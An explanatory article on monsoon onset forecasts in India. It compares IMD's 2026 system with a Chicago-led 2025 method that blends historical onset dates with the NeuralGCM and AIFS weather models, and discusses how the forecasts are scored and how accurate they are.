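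### Forecasts that came too late

The difference between declared and rainfall-based onset caused trouble in the 2025 programme. The team selected 32 grid cells, each 2° of latitude by 2° of longitude, or roughly 200 km across. Only 28 received forecasts because the monsoon had passed the southernmost cells before the messages began.

The programme kept sending forecasts to farmers in each cell until IMD had declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of it. By the Moron–Robertson definition, lasting rain had begun in seven cells before the first forecast went out. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after onset. Some farmers therefore received a message about when the monsoon might arrive even though lasting rain had already started.

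The team could not easily have avoided this by following its own definition, because it takes 30 days of rainfall records to confirm that a wet spell was the true onset. IMD's declaration was at least available at the time. The team could instead have stopped forecasting after the first sufficiently wet spell, but if that spell was a false start, farmers would have had no forecast just when they needed to know whether the rain would return.

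Aitken and colleagues excluded these late forecasts when they measured the system's accuracy. That is reasonable for judging the model, which cannot usefully predict an event that has already happened, but it means the published scores leave out one way the service failed some of the people it was meant to help.

The same ambiguity affects the only accuracy figure officials gave for IMD's 2026 system. According to Rediff, Singh put the model's error at around four days but did not specify whether IMD had measured this against the onset date based on local rainfall or IMD's own declared date for the monsoon's advance. Where those dates are two weeks apart, a forecast within four days of one is at least ten days off the other.

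## How are AI models and past rainfall combined into a four-week forecast?

For the 2025 forecasts, the Chicago-led team used the dates when lasting rain had begun in each area since 1901 to calculate probabilities for the coming weeks. It also ran two AI weather models to predict that year's rain, then weighted the two sources using an equation fitted to past monsoons. IMD's 2026 system also combines models with past rainfall, but IMD has not published its equation or the names of its models.

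### What IMD has disclosed

Singh said at the launch that the monsoon forecast "combines existing numerical weather prediction models with AI", Rediff reported. Numerical weather prediction is physics-based forecasting. SuperKalam says the system blends predictions from two forecasting models and uses about a century of weather records.

Singh's description suggests that IMD did not use the same two models that were blended in the 2025 system, since neither of those was a conventional physics-based model.

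His description fits at least two designs. IMD may blend an AI weather model's forecast with a physics-based one, or it may blend two physics-based forecasts and use AI only to correct their errors. The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology's *Extended Range Prediction* page lists, as one of the group's aims, using AI to improve its forecasts up to four weeks ahead. That fits the second design at least as well as the first.

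If IMD does use an AI weather model, candidates include Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet, which the Ministry of Earth Sciences' *Parliament Question* (2026), from March, lists as models used for experimental forecasts. In August the ministry told parliament that it had three AI-based global models in operation, according to ThePrint's *India rolls out 3 AI-based models for faster, more accurate weather forecasts* (2026). These may be the same three, but the article doesn't name them, and it describes them as helping to predict severe weather, not the monsoon's arrival.

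The choice of model would matter. Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models on monsoon onset. At lead times of 16 to 30 days, only GraphCast had both a larger average error and more false alarms than climatology in every test period. They did not test Pangu-Weather or FourCastNet.

A simpler explanation for the weekly schedule is that the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology designed its blending framework to feed into the agriculture ministry's advisory system, which already worked week by week. Both details come from *IMD keeping pace with evolving trends*, a newspaper column by a former chief secretary of Andhra Pradesh. The ministry was the customer for both the 2025 and 2026 forecasts, so their similar format is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

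The two groups also talked directly. Aitken and colleagues thank Mohapatra, Ravichandran and Suryachandra Rao for "fruitful discussions". Rao is a director of the project at the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology that includes extended range prediction. These discussions do not show that IMD adopted the Chicago team's method.

IMD has not said how much weight each model gets, whether the weights change between the first week and the fourth, or how many past monsoons it used to set them.

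### The institute's extended range system

The extended range forecast is probably the best-documented part of IMD's system. The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology began developing it in 2011 from the Climate Forecast System, a physics-based model of the atmosphere, ocean and land created by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. The institute added its own way of varying the starting conditions to produce an ensemble of forecasts, and later combined several versions of the model. IMD took over the system in 2016 and has since used it for weekly farming bulletins.

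Forecasts for about ten days to a month ahead are unusually hard to make. The atmosphere's present state largely determines the weather for the first few days, while slower influences such as sea temperature matter more over a season. In between, the effect of the present state is fading, but the slower influences do not yet dominate.

The institute has since developed a second version, which also varies the model's physics. A global model's grid cells are too large to represent individual clouds, so the model uses approximate formulas for how moist air rises and how cloud droplets turn into rain. Scientists disagree about which formulas are best, so the second version runs six combinations of them, each from three slightly different starting conditions, to produce 18 forecasts. If all 18 predict rain in the third week, the prediction does not depend on one choice of formula.

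The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology reports that an ensemble of this kind forecast better than the existing system up to three weeks ahead during the monsoon. It extended the useful forecast range by two to four days for many of the country's meteorological subdivisions. The institute says work remains to be done on the fourth week.

IMD's monsoon forecast covers the fourth week, but the probabilities for that week probably come mostly from past rainfall, unless the AI component is much better at that range. IMD has not said which version of the extended range system it uses.

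### Turning past onset dates into a probability curve

The 2025 system is far easier to examine because Aitken and colleagues published its equations and code, and the team put its forecasts in a public archive as it produced them. For each 2° grid cell, the system gave the probability of local onset in each of the next four weeks and the probability that onset would come later.

For each cell, the team had 124 years of rainfall records and thus up to 124 onset dates. Simply counting how many fell in each week would be unreliable where the dates are sparse. If onset came on 9 July in one year and 12 July in another, but never on 10 or 11 July, onset on the 10th or 11th would still be possible.

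The team therefore smoothed the dates with a kernel density estimate. It replaced each past onset date with a small bell curve centred on that date, then averaged all the curves:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N^σ(x − dᵢ)

Here f(x) is the probability density for onset on date x, n is the number of past years, and d₁ to dₙ are the onset dates in those years. N^σ is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ days. The area under f between two dates is the probability that onset falls between them.

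σ controls the smoothing. If σ were four days, about two-thirds of the weight for an onset on 20 June would fall between 16 and 24 June. A very small σ would leave a spike at every past onset date, while a very large one would blur the difference between early June and late July. The team chose σ with the Sheather–Jones method, which uses the data to estimate the width that will give the smallest error.

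The resulting curve is the same climatology baseline as before, but it gives a probability for each date instead of a single average. It does not change during the season.

### Updating the curve when the rain is late

A fixed climatological curve becomes misleading as the season goes on because it still includes onset dates that have already passed. Suppose a place has 20 past onsets, of which 14 came by 24 June and three in the week after. If lasting rain has not begun by the evening of 24 June in a new year, only the six years with later onsets are comparable. Onset came in the next week in three of those six, so the better estimate is 3/6, or 50 percent, rather than the 3/20, or 15 percent, that the fixed curve gives.

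Suppose also that two of the remaining onsets came in the second week and one in the third. Without smoothing, the probabilities are:

| Period after 24 June | Past onsets | Climatology | Given no onset by 24 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 15% | 50% |
| Week 2 | 2 | 10% | 33% |
| Week 3 | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| Week 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

This is the evolving-expectations model. The team applied the same calculation to the smooth curve:

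P(onset in week j, given none by today) = (area under the curve in week j) / (area under the curve after today)

The calculation is a simple case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here, the evidence is that the rains have not started, which every farmer knows.

The effect is just as large in real data. For a cell centred at 18°N, 80°E, in south-central India, Aitken and colleagues calculate that climatology gives a 9 percent chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If onset has not happened by 26 June, the evolving-expectations model gives a 42 percent chance for the same week. Dividing 9 by 42 shows that climatology puts only about a fifth of onsets after 26 June, so a monsoon that has not arrived by then is already later than in most years.

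The team used this model both as an input to the forecast and as the baseline the forecast had to outperform. A farmer who trusted the 9 percent would have been worse off than one who ignored the forecast and relied on experience.

The evolving-expectations model uses only one fact about the current year, that onset has not yet come. On a given date, it gives a cell the same probabilities whether the monsoon is advancing quickly towards it or has stalled 500 km to the south. The AI models supply the missing information about the current year.

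### How NeuralGCM and AIFS make a forecast

NeuralGCM, developed by Google, is a hybrid of physics and machine learning. One part, the dynamical core, uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how air moves around the globe. A neural network handles the processes that are too small for the grid, such as the growth of clouds, for which a conventional model needs hand-written formulas. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets by trial and error. At each time step, the model adds the two parts together:

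new state = old state + change from the equations + change from the neural network

The developers made the dynamical core differentiable, so they can calculate how a small adjustment to the network would alter the whole model's forecast, and can train the network while it runs with the physics. The version used for the monsoon learned rainfall from satellite estimates for 2001 to 2018.

NeuralGCM includes random variations, and Aitken and colleagues used an ensemble of 30 runs. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* gives the number as 32, but Aitken and colleagues' paper is the better source. The model uses a coarse grid, with cells of about 2.8°, and can run on a single laptop, according to the University of Chicago.

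AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, relies entirely on what it learned from past weather and contains no explicit equations for the atmosphere. It takes the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. A 40-day forecast takes 160 steps, and an error in one step carries over into the next. The team used a version that produces a single forecast and gives no probabilities by itself.

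Neither model was trained specifically to forecast the monsoon's arrival. Masiwal and colleagues note that AI weather models are usually trained to reduce their average error over the whole globe on time scales of less than a day. Most also learned rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather whose rain data has known weaknesses. It was therefore unclear whether such models would be useful for predicting the start of India's rainy season weeks ahead.

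Both models need a starting description of the whole atmosphere, including places with no instruments. Weather centres produce one several times a day by combining observations from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a recent forecast from a physics-based model. The 2025 forecasts used starting conditions from the US and European centres. The AI models therefore still depended on physics-based models for their starting conditions, although they replaced the computationally intensive calculation of future weather.

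The hindcasts started from ERA5, which its producers compile afterwards with more data than a forecaster has on the day. The live forecasts may therefore have had slightly worse starting conditions than the hindcasts used to test and set up the system.

### Why the team chose these two

In the team's paper, Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was consistently best across all measures and regions, and that there were too few test years to rank the models definitively. According to the University of Chicago's article, NeuralGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed" other AI and conventional models, which is a stronger claim than the paper's. The European centre's physics-based model also performed well.

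The choice of models was partly practical. GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, matched or beat the others on several measures over the longer test period, but producing many years of hindcasts with it took a lot of computing. NeuralGCM and AIFS were both public and much faster to run.

The blending equation is fitted to hindcasts. If AIFS tends to predict too much rain in week three, for example, the equation can account for this only if it is fitted to many past forecasts from the same version of AIFS. Weather centres often change their physics-based models, and the hindcasts they provide may come from a different configuration than the live forecasts. With an AI model, the team could run the version it intended to use on every past season it needed.

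### Reducing 40 days of rain to a few numbers

Each model run forecasts rainfall for every day and every cell. The team started new runs twice a week from May and reduced each forecast to a few numbers related to the wet spell and the dry spell, the two parts of the onset definition.

For each of the four weeks, the team found the wettest five-day period beginning in that week and subtracted the cell's rainfall threshold from that period's total. If the threshold is 40 mm and AIFS predicts 52 mm for the wettest period in week one and 18 mm for the wettest in week two, the results are +12 and −22. The team also found the driest ten-day period beginning in each week.

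These periods can run past the end of the week. A ten-day period that begins on day 28 ends on day 37, within the models' 40 days. The forecasts therefore contain some information about dry spells after a late onset, but they do not cover the full 30 days that the definition requires.

The five numbers for each week are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | Probability of onset in that week from the evolving-expectations model, converted to log-odds |
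| α | Rain in AIFS's wettest five days, minus the local threshold |
| ν | Rain in NeuralGCM's wettest five days, minus the local threshold |
| β | Rain in AIFS's driest ten days |
| μ | Rain in NeuralGCM's driest ten days |

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability p has log-odds π = log(p / (1 − p)), so 50 percent becomes 0 and 33 percent becomes about −0.7. A probability of zero would become minus infinity and make the equation useless, so the team kept p between 0.0001 and 0.99.

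For NeuralGCM, the team averaged each day's rain over all 30 runs before looking for wet and dry spells. This is simple but discards information. For example, every run might predict a 60 mm wet spell, with ten runs putting it in week two, ten in week three and ten in week four. If the timing within each week is the same and the other days are dry, the averaged forecast has three spells of only 20 mm, so it misses the 40 mm threshold that all 30 runs reach.

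The blending equation can partly make up for this because it uses the amount of rainfall rather than a simple yes or no. Fitting it to past seasons can show that an average of 20 mm in week three is already a promising sign.

### The blending equation

The last step is a multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical method for calculating the probabilities of several outcomes when only one can happen. The five possible outcomes are onset in week one, two, three or four, or later. For each week k, the equation compares the probability of onset in that week with the probability of onset after week four:

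log(Pₖ / P_later) = cₖ + Σⱼ (t₁πⱼ + t₂αⱼ + t₃νⱼ + t₄πⱼαⱼ + t₅πⱼνⱼ + t₆αⱼνⱼ + t₇πⱼαⱼνⱼ + t₈βⱼ + t₉μⱼ)

The sum runs over all four weeks, j = 1 to 4. The constant cₖ and the weights t₁ to t₉ come from fitting the equation to the monsoons of 2000 to 2024. Each weight has a separate value for every combination of j and k, so the forecast for one week can affect the probability for another. If AIFS predicts heavy rain in week one and almost none in week two, the dry forecast for week two can lower the probability of a true onset in week one.

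The results are easiest to read as ratios. Suppose the equation makes onset in week one 3 times as likely as onset after week four, with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 for the next three weeks. "Later" has a ratio of 1 by definition. The five ratios add up to 6.8, and dividing each by that total gives the forecast:

| Outcome | Ratio to "later" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3.0 | 44% |
| Week 2 | 1.5 | 22% |
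| Week 3 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Week 4 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Later | 1.0 | 15% |

Fitting the equation to real onsets also calibrates the probabilities. NeuralGCM's raw probabilities are overconfident. If onset followed a strong signal from the models only half the time in past seasons, the fitted equation will tend to give onset a probability of about 50 percent when that signal appears, however many runs agree.

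The terms that multiply two or three numbers together are interactions. They let the importance of one piece of information depend on another. Take the term πα, which combines the historical probability with the rain predicted by AIFS, and suppose that each extra millimetre of predicted rain adds 0.06 + 0.01π to the log-odds. (These weights are invented.) Suppose also that AIFS predicts 20 mm more than the threshold, and that the only possible outcomes are onset this week and onset after week four:

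- In late June, history gives onset this week a 50 percent chance, so π is 0. The forecast adds 1.2 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 77 percent.
- In early June, history gives it a 5 percent chance, so π is about −3. The same forecast adds only 0.6 and raises the probability to about 9 percent.

In early June, a heavy wet spell is more likely to be a false start, so the equation gives it less weight. Even without this interaction, the low starting probability would have kept the early June forecast to about 15 percent, and the interaction lowers it further.

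Interactions can also have the opposite effect. AIFS and the historical record both tend to favour onset in the usual weeks, so when they agree, they are partly repeating the same information. Aitken and colleagues explain that a negative weight on πα keeps this from making the forecast overconfident. The term αν can do the same when AIFS and NeuralGCM agree. The past seasons determine which effect is stronger for each week.

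The dry-spell numbers, β and μ, are not multiplied by the historical probability. A damaging dry spell would usually fall in a later week than the onset it cancels, so multiplying these numbers by the probability of onset in the dry spell's own week would make little sense.

### Too many weights for the data?

For each of the four weeks, the equation has 37 values to fit (nine weights for each of the four forecast weeks, plus a constant), or 148 in all. The team trained it on at most 800 local onsets, from 32 grid cells over 25 years. Those onsets are far from independent, because a stalled monsoon arrives late in many neighbouring cells at once.

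An equation with this many weights can fit chance patterns in past data that will not recur. To guard against this, the team used leave-one-year-out cross-validation. For each year, it fitted the equation to the other 24 years and then forecast the year left out. It also compared the full equation with simpler versions that omitted some of the rainfall terms.

Even with cross-validation, the equation could give the AI models too much weight. The models were trained on data from most years between 2000 and 2024, so their hindcasts for those years could be more accurate than their live forecasts. Aitken and colleagues think the effect is unlikely to be large, because the models were not trained to predict monsoon onset and, in the earlier tests, did not do noticeably better in the years included in their training data.

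The forecast is weekly because a daily one would have far too many weights to estimate from 800 onsets. The number of weights grows with roughly the square of the number of periods, so the same equation with 28 daily periods instead of four weekly ones would need more than 7,000.

The historical part of the system does not need all 124 years of its rainfall records. When the team built the evolving-expectations model from fewer years, that model became less accurate by itself, but the blended forecast remained almost as accurate. The AI forecasts seem to contain some of the same information about when the monsoon usually arrives. This result is encouraging for regions such as East Africa, where rainfall records are shorter.

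### Why not simply average the models?

The usual way to combine forecasts is a weighted average. A forecaster might give AIFS 30 percent of the weight, NeuralGCM 40 percent and the historical record 30 percent. This often works well and needs only a few weights, but it has two drawbacks for forecasting monsoon onset.

An average with fixed weights gives the AI models the same influence at every lead time, even though their forecasts become less useful further ahead. A rainfall forecast for the next few days contains a lot of information that the historical record lacks, but a forecast for week four contains very little. Weights that are right for the first week therefore give the models too much influence in the fourth. The blending equation can weight the models heavily at first and then shift towards the historical probabilities.

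An average also cannot be more confident than the most confident forecast in it. Suppose that onset in a certain week normally has a 30 percent chance, and that two models with independent information each raise it to 60 percent. Their average is still 60 percent, but combining them by Bayes' rule gives 84 percent, because the second model adds evidence. Real weather models share much of their information, so the right answer would lie between 60 and 84 percent. Fitting the blending equation to past seasons can show roughly where.

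To give averaging its best chance, Aitken and colleagues chose the weights for the average after seeing the results for 2000 to 2024. The blended forecast still did better over those years. For 1965 to 1978, it did better on two of three measures, and the best average did slightly better on the third. These averages used fixed weights, however. Using separate weights for each week would remove one of the two drawbacks, and the average might then come closer to the blended forecast with far fewer values to fit.

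### Adding physics-based models to a blend

The 2025 equation did not include any physics-based forecasts, though the team looked at them when it reviewed the results twice a week. Aitken and colleagues say that others could add them. A model improves a blend only if it contains information that the other models lack, so the most accurate model is not necessarily the best one to add. A physics-based model that makes different mistakes from NeuralGCM and AIFS could improve the blend more than a third AI model with a better score.

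IMD's mix of physics-based models and AI could therefore be an advantage. But blending them requires hindcasts from every model, and the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology mentions a 15-year set for the model behind its extended range system. If IMD had only those years, it would have 15 onsets per place to learn the weights from, ten fewer than the Chicago-led team had, and would probably need a simpler equation.

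## How accurate are these forecasts?

In tests on past monsoons, the Chicago-led team's 2025 system predicted local onset more accurately than forecasts based on the historical record. The advantage was clear for the coming week and small by the fourth week. Officials have given only one accuracy figure for IMD's 2026 system, an error of about four days, with too little detail to interpret it.

### IMD's four-day error

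Singh said at the launch that the monsoon forecast had a "model error margin of around four days", Rediff reported. He did not say how far in advance the forecast achieves that accuracy. An error of four days would be ordinary for a forecast made one week before onset but remarkable for one made four weeks before.

The phrase is also ambiguous statistically. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that the monsoon is as likely to arrive before the forecast date as after it. "Four days" could then be the standard deviation of the errors. It could be the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction. Or it could be a margin that the errors rarely exceed, for example one that holds 95 percent of the time. The three readings describe very different forecasts:

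| Meaning of "four days" | Standard deviation | Onsets within four days of the forecast | Onsets more than a week off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin that holds 95% of the time | 2.0 days | 95% | Under 0.1% |
| Standard deviation | 4.0 days | 68% | 8% |
| Mean absolute error | 5.0 days | 57% | 16% |

IMD's usage elsewhere suggests that Singh meant a margin of some kind. For its forecast of the whole season's rainfall, the Ministry of Earth Sciences gives a "model error" of 5 percent of normal rainfall in April and 4 percent in late May, and it calls the forecast accurate if the actual rainfall falls within that range. It reports the "average absolute error" separately, as 2.28 percent for 2021 to 2024. The yearly Kerala forecast likewise has a stated model error of four days, but its average error was 2.6 days over the fifteen years examined earlier. If Singh used the term the same way, the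 new system's average error would be roughly two and a half days, though he may have been speaking loosely.

The monsoon reached Kerala in June 2026 about nine days after IMD's forecast date. An editorial in Deccan Chronicle subtracted the forecast's four-day margin and described the monsoon as effectively about five days late. This treats the margin as a limit on the error. But if four days is a standard deviation or a mean absolute error, errors of more than four days should occur in three or four years out of ten.

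IMD's four-day figure also needs a baseline. The official onset dates have a standard deviation of five to eight days over most of the country, and *Timely Onset Of Monsoon Over Kerala* (Sharma, 2026) gives nearly a week for Kerala. If onset dates follow a bell curve, always predicting the normal date would give a mean absolute error of about 4.0 to 6.4 days across that five-to-eight-day range. If IMD's four days is a mean absolute error, a farmer where the onset date varies least could do just as well with the normal date from a calendar.

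IMD's forecast gives probabilities, so IMD had to convert them into a date before it could measure an error in days. It has not said how it did this. If the forecast gives one probability per week and IMD used the middle of the most likely week, even a forecast that always picked the right week would be off by 1.7 days on average.

Goemkarponn reported two "successful trial runs" but gave no years, lead times or scores, so the report does not establish how accurate the forecasts are. Even if each trial covered a full season, two seasons provide only two onsets per block. Including thousands of blocks adds less evidence than it might seem to, because a single stall in the monsoon's advance delays hundreds of neighbouring blocks at once. The India Meteorological Department has published checks of other forecasts, including a chapter on the accuracy of its heavy-rain forecasts in its report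 on the 2025 monsoon, but it has not published a similar check of the block-level monsoon forecast.

### Ways to measure accuracy

The Chicago-led team published its scores. It used three measures for forecasts that name a date and three for forecasts that give probabilities.

The mean absolute error for dates is the average gap, in days, between the predicted and actual onset. In its tests, the team calculated it only from forecasts that predicted an onset. A model that predicts onset only when the signs are strong can therefore have a low error while missing many onsets, so readers need to consider the miss rate as well.

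The miss rate is the share of actual onsets in a forecast window, such as the next 15 days, for which the model predicted no onset in that window.

The false alarm rate, as Masiwal and colleagues define it, is

false alarms / (false alarms + correct forecasts of no onset)

An onset forecast counts as a false alarm if its date is more than three days off, or more than five days off for forecasts 16 to 30 days ahead. For example, if a model predicts onset tomorrow and the rain arrives in two weeks, the forecast is a false alarm even though the rain came within the 15-day window.

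The team's web page of live forecasts, *Forecast Issued* (2025), defines the false alarm rate differently, as the share of predicted onsets that did not happen. Suppose a model predicts onset ten times, four of those times wrongly, and correctly predicts no onset 40 times. Its false alarm rate is 4/44, or 9 percent, by the paper's definition and 4/10, or 40 percent, by the web page's. The web page's figure is more useful to a farmer who has just received a forecast of onset.

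For probabilities, the simplest measure is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the results. Lower is better. Suppose that onset comes in week two after this forecast:

| Outcome | Forecast probability | What happened | Squared difference |
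|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Week 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 |
| Week 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Week 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Later | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.335** |

A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that is certain of the wrong week scores 2. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each outcome a 20 percent chance would score 0.80.

The Brier score doesn't measure how close the wrong weeks were to the right one, but the ranked probability score does, by comparing running totals. In the example, the forecast's running totals are 0.10, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, while the outcome's are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 0.195. If the same probabilities are rearranged so that "later" gets 25 percent, week one 5 percent, and weeks three and four 10 percent each, the Brier score is still 0.335. The ranked probability score doubles to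 0.39, because more of the probability is far from week two.

The last measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), is the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen period in which onset came than to a randomly chosen period in which it did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the period with the onset always got the higher probability. AUC does not test calibration, since halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

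To express a Brier score or ranked probability score as skill, the team compared it with the score of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

The forecast in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.335/0.80, or 58 percent, relative to the forecaster who gave all five outcomes equal chances. The historical record is a much harder baseline to beat.

### The benchmark of seven models

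The benchmark by Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts:

| Model | Type | Years of training data | Years of hindcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | Physics-based | None | 2004–2023 |
| AIFS | AI | 1979–2022 | 1965–2024 |
| FuXi | AI | 1979–2017 | 1965–2024 |
| FuXi-S2S | AI | 1950–2016 | 2002–2021 |
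| GraphCast | AI | 1979–2017 | 1965–2024 |
| GenCast | AI | 1979–2018 | 1965–1978 and 2019–2024 |
| NeuralGCM | AI and physics | 2001–2018 | 1965–2024 |

The University of Chicago says the team tested seven models over nearly 60 monsoon seasons. This is true of four of them.

The researchers started each model twice a week from early May until the actual onset. Many studies of this kind instead start their hindcasts shortly before a known event, which leaves little opportunity for false alarms and relies on knowledge that a real forecaster in May doesn't have.

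They compared the predicted rain with IMD's rain-gauge records in cells of 4° by 4°, about 400 km across. Ten of these cells cover the monsoon core zone. For models that produce an ensemble, they counted onset as predicted only if at least half the runs predicted it. The baseline was each cell's average onset date since 1901.

The team used four test periods. The first, 2019 to 2024, came after most of the models' training data. The second added 1965 to 1978 to those six years, and the third covered 1965 to 2024 in full. The fourth, 2004 to 2021, was the period for which nearly all the models had forecasts.

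For 2019 to 2024, most models' forecasts of the onset date in the core zone, made up to 15 days ahead, were about two days more accurate than the historical average. The models also missed fewer onsets, with about the same rate of false alarms. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the average date, and some were worse. IFS and GenCast beat the historical average on all three date measures up to about three weeks ahead.

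The models did better relative to the historical average when the test included 1965 to 1978, largely because that average was less accurate over the longer period. Onset dates were more unusual in those years, and the error of the historical average rose by about a day. Most models then at least matched it in forecasts made 16 to 30 days ahead.

All the models did better on the wind-based onset. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, their errors were typically three to four days smaller than the baseline's, and most still beat it at 16 to 30 days.

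The probability forecasts from IFS, GenCast and NeuralGCM were more accurate than the historical record on all three measures up to 15 days ahead, and some skill lasted to about 20 days. But all the ensemble models were overconfident, because onset occurred less often than most of their forecasts implied. FuXi-S2S predicted onset dates better than the baseline up to 15 days ahead, but its Brier score was worse. Only three of the years from 2019 to 2024 could be used to test it, so this difference may be due to chance.

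*Decision-oriented benchmarking of AI weather models for subseasonal monsoon onset forecasts* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI models' performance as comparable to that of the physics-based IFS, so the benchmark does not show that AI is more accurate for this task. The AI models' advantage is that they are fast enough to run decades of hindcasts. A press article on the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative's website goes much further, reporting that the models "aced their test" in 2025 and in some regions predicted the rain's arrival 30 days ahead. The models may have achieved that lead time in some places, but the benchmark gives little reason to expect it regularly.

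### How the blended forecast scored

Farmers received the blended forecast, not the raw output of either AI model. Aitken and colleagues tested the blend against climatology and the evolving-expectations model on 2° by 2° cells, each a quarter the area of the benchmark's cells.

| Period | Against climatology | Against the evolving-expectations model |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | Brier score about 25% better in week 1, with a smaller gain each week to week 4 | About 15% better in week 1, and still slightly better in week 4 |
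| 1965–1978 | Better, but by less | Better up to week 3 |
| 2025, all weeks together | Brier score and ranked probability score about 20% better | Better on all three measures |

The difference between the two baselines matters. In the first week, the evolving-expectations model by itself improves on climatology by about 10 percentage points. About two-fifths of the blend's 25 percent gain therefore comes from recognising that the rain has not started, which a farmer already knows. The AI models can take credit only for the rest. (Aitken and colleagues also give the first-week gain over climatology as 30 percent elsewhere in the paper, but 25 percent fits their other figures better.)

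Over all four weeks, the blend improved on climatology's Brier score by 5 to 10 percent and on its ranked probability score by 20 to 25 percent. AUC rose by three to five percentage points. For 2000 to 2024, climatology had a Brier score of 0.583, so the blend's was between about 0.52 and 0.55. Knowing the local history lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.58, a much larger improvement than the one from adding the AI models and this year's delay. The larger gain in the ranked probability score suggests that when the blend was wrong about the week, it was often off by only a week or so.

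The blend's probabilities were also well calibrated in both past periods, unlike NeuralGCM's raw ones. Calibration matters to farmers who take a forecast at face value. If events forecast at 70 percent happen only half the time, a farmer could take a risk they would have rejected at 50 percent.

Neither AI model's forecasts were good enough to send out on their own. Even after calibration, NeuralGCM did not beat the evolving-expectations model more than one or two weeks ahead in tests on 2000 to 2024. The team ruled out forecasts that could not beat this baseline, because some farmers would have replaced their own guess with a worse one.

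Aitken and colleagues write that the first-week score is similar to the skill of leading US and European models at forecasting rain four to five days ahead. They caution that the comparison is indirect because those forecasts cover daily rain in other parts of the world. They also note that leading models show almost no skill, or negative skill, at predicting weekly rainfall three to four weeks ahead. The blend's small advantage at that range is unusual, but it disappeared by week four in the 1965 to 1978 test.

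### Reasons to discount the scores

The samples are small. The six most recent test years and ten core-zone cells give 60 onsets, but these provide less evidence than 60 independent cases would, because neighbouring cells tend to be early or late together. A one-day difference between two models over six years could easily be due to chance, so the researchers added older years and chose not to rank the models.

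The overlap between training and testing is a more serious concern, because AIFS learned from data up to 2022 and only two of the 25 test years, 2000 to 2024, were entirely new to it. Aitken and colleagues expect the overlap to have little effect. The 1965 to 1978 test is more direct evidence, because neither AIFS nor NeuralGCM was trained on those years. The blend still beat both baselines there, but by less. Either the overlap had inflated the recent scores, or the poorer weather observations before satellites made the older forecasts worse, and the test can't show which.

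The team also chose its models after seeing their scores, which creates a "winner's curse". If seven equally good models had average errors that varied by chance, with a standard deviation of half a day, the one with the best score would look about 0.7 days better than it really is. Aitken and colleagues think this effect was small because the models they examined had similar skill. This is reasonable because picking the best of several close scores cannot inflate the result by much.

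The team also acknowledges that the 1965 to 1978 results contributed to the choice of AIFS and NeuralGCM, so those years were not a fully independent test. This is less worrying given the team's account during the 2025 season. According to *Forecast Issued*, the team first narrowed five AI models down to these two using 2018 to 2023, and only then tested the two on the older years. The older results could have led the team to reject either model, but they had little influence on which two were selected.

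The same problem applies to the blending equation, which the team chose from several versions using the 2000 to 2024 scores. Aitken and colleagues answer that the bias is usually small when there are few versions, and that it does not affect scores from other years.

The team selected the 32 cells partly because the AI models had performed well there, which its list of possible biases leaves out. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the system would do in an average part of India. But the blend also improved on the evolving-expectations model over a wide area, which suggests that the gains were not confined to a few favorable cells.

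The choice of baseline affects the benchmark's results more than the blend's. Suppose the average onset date at some place is 15 June and the rain has still not come by 20 June. The benchmark's baseline cannot predict a later date, so it misses the onset whenever it comes. A model could beat it by predicting rain at some point in the next two weeks. Part of the AI models' advantage in the benchmark may therefore come from the baseline's inability to adjust when the rain is late, which any farmer would do. In the blend's tests, the evolving-expectations model outperformed NeuralGCM's raw probabilities, although NeuralGCM had shown skill against climatology.

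Even the evolving-expectations model leaves out some of what many farmers know, such as radio news that the monsoon has stalled two states away. Aitken and colleagues say including everything each farmer knows would be infeasible. The blend's 15 percent first-week gain is therefore probably an upper estimate of what it adds for a well-informed farmer.

### Why 2025 was a hard test

Several of these problems do not apply to the 2025 season. It came after both AI models' training data ended, and the team publicly archived its forecasts as it made them, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

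The year was also unusual. The monsoon reached Kerala early and brought heavy rain to the south, but central India then stayed mostly dry from 28 May to 17 June. In past years, the monsoon had typically advanced steadily north in early June. A good forecast had to predict both the early start and the long pause.

Masiwal and colleagues found that AIFS and NeuralGCM both did so in forecasts started on 20 May, four weeks before the dry period ended. They reproduced the early burst of rain, the pause and the later strengthening of the winds. The team's scores for the core zone over the whole season are more mixed:

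| Measure | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–15 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean absolute error | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
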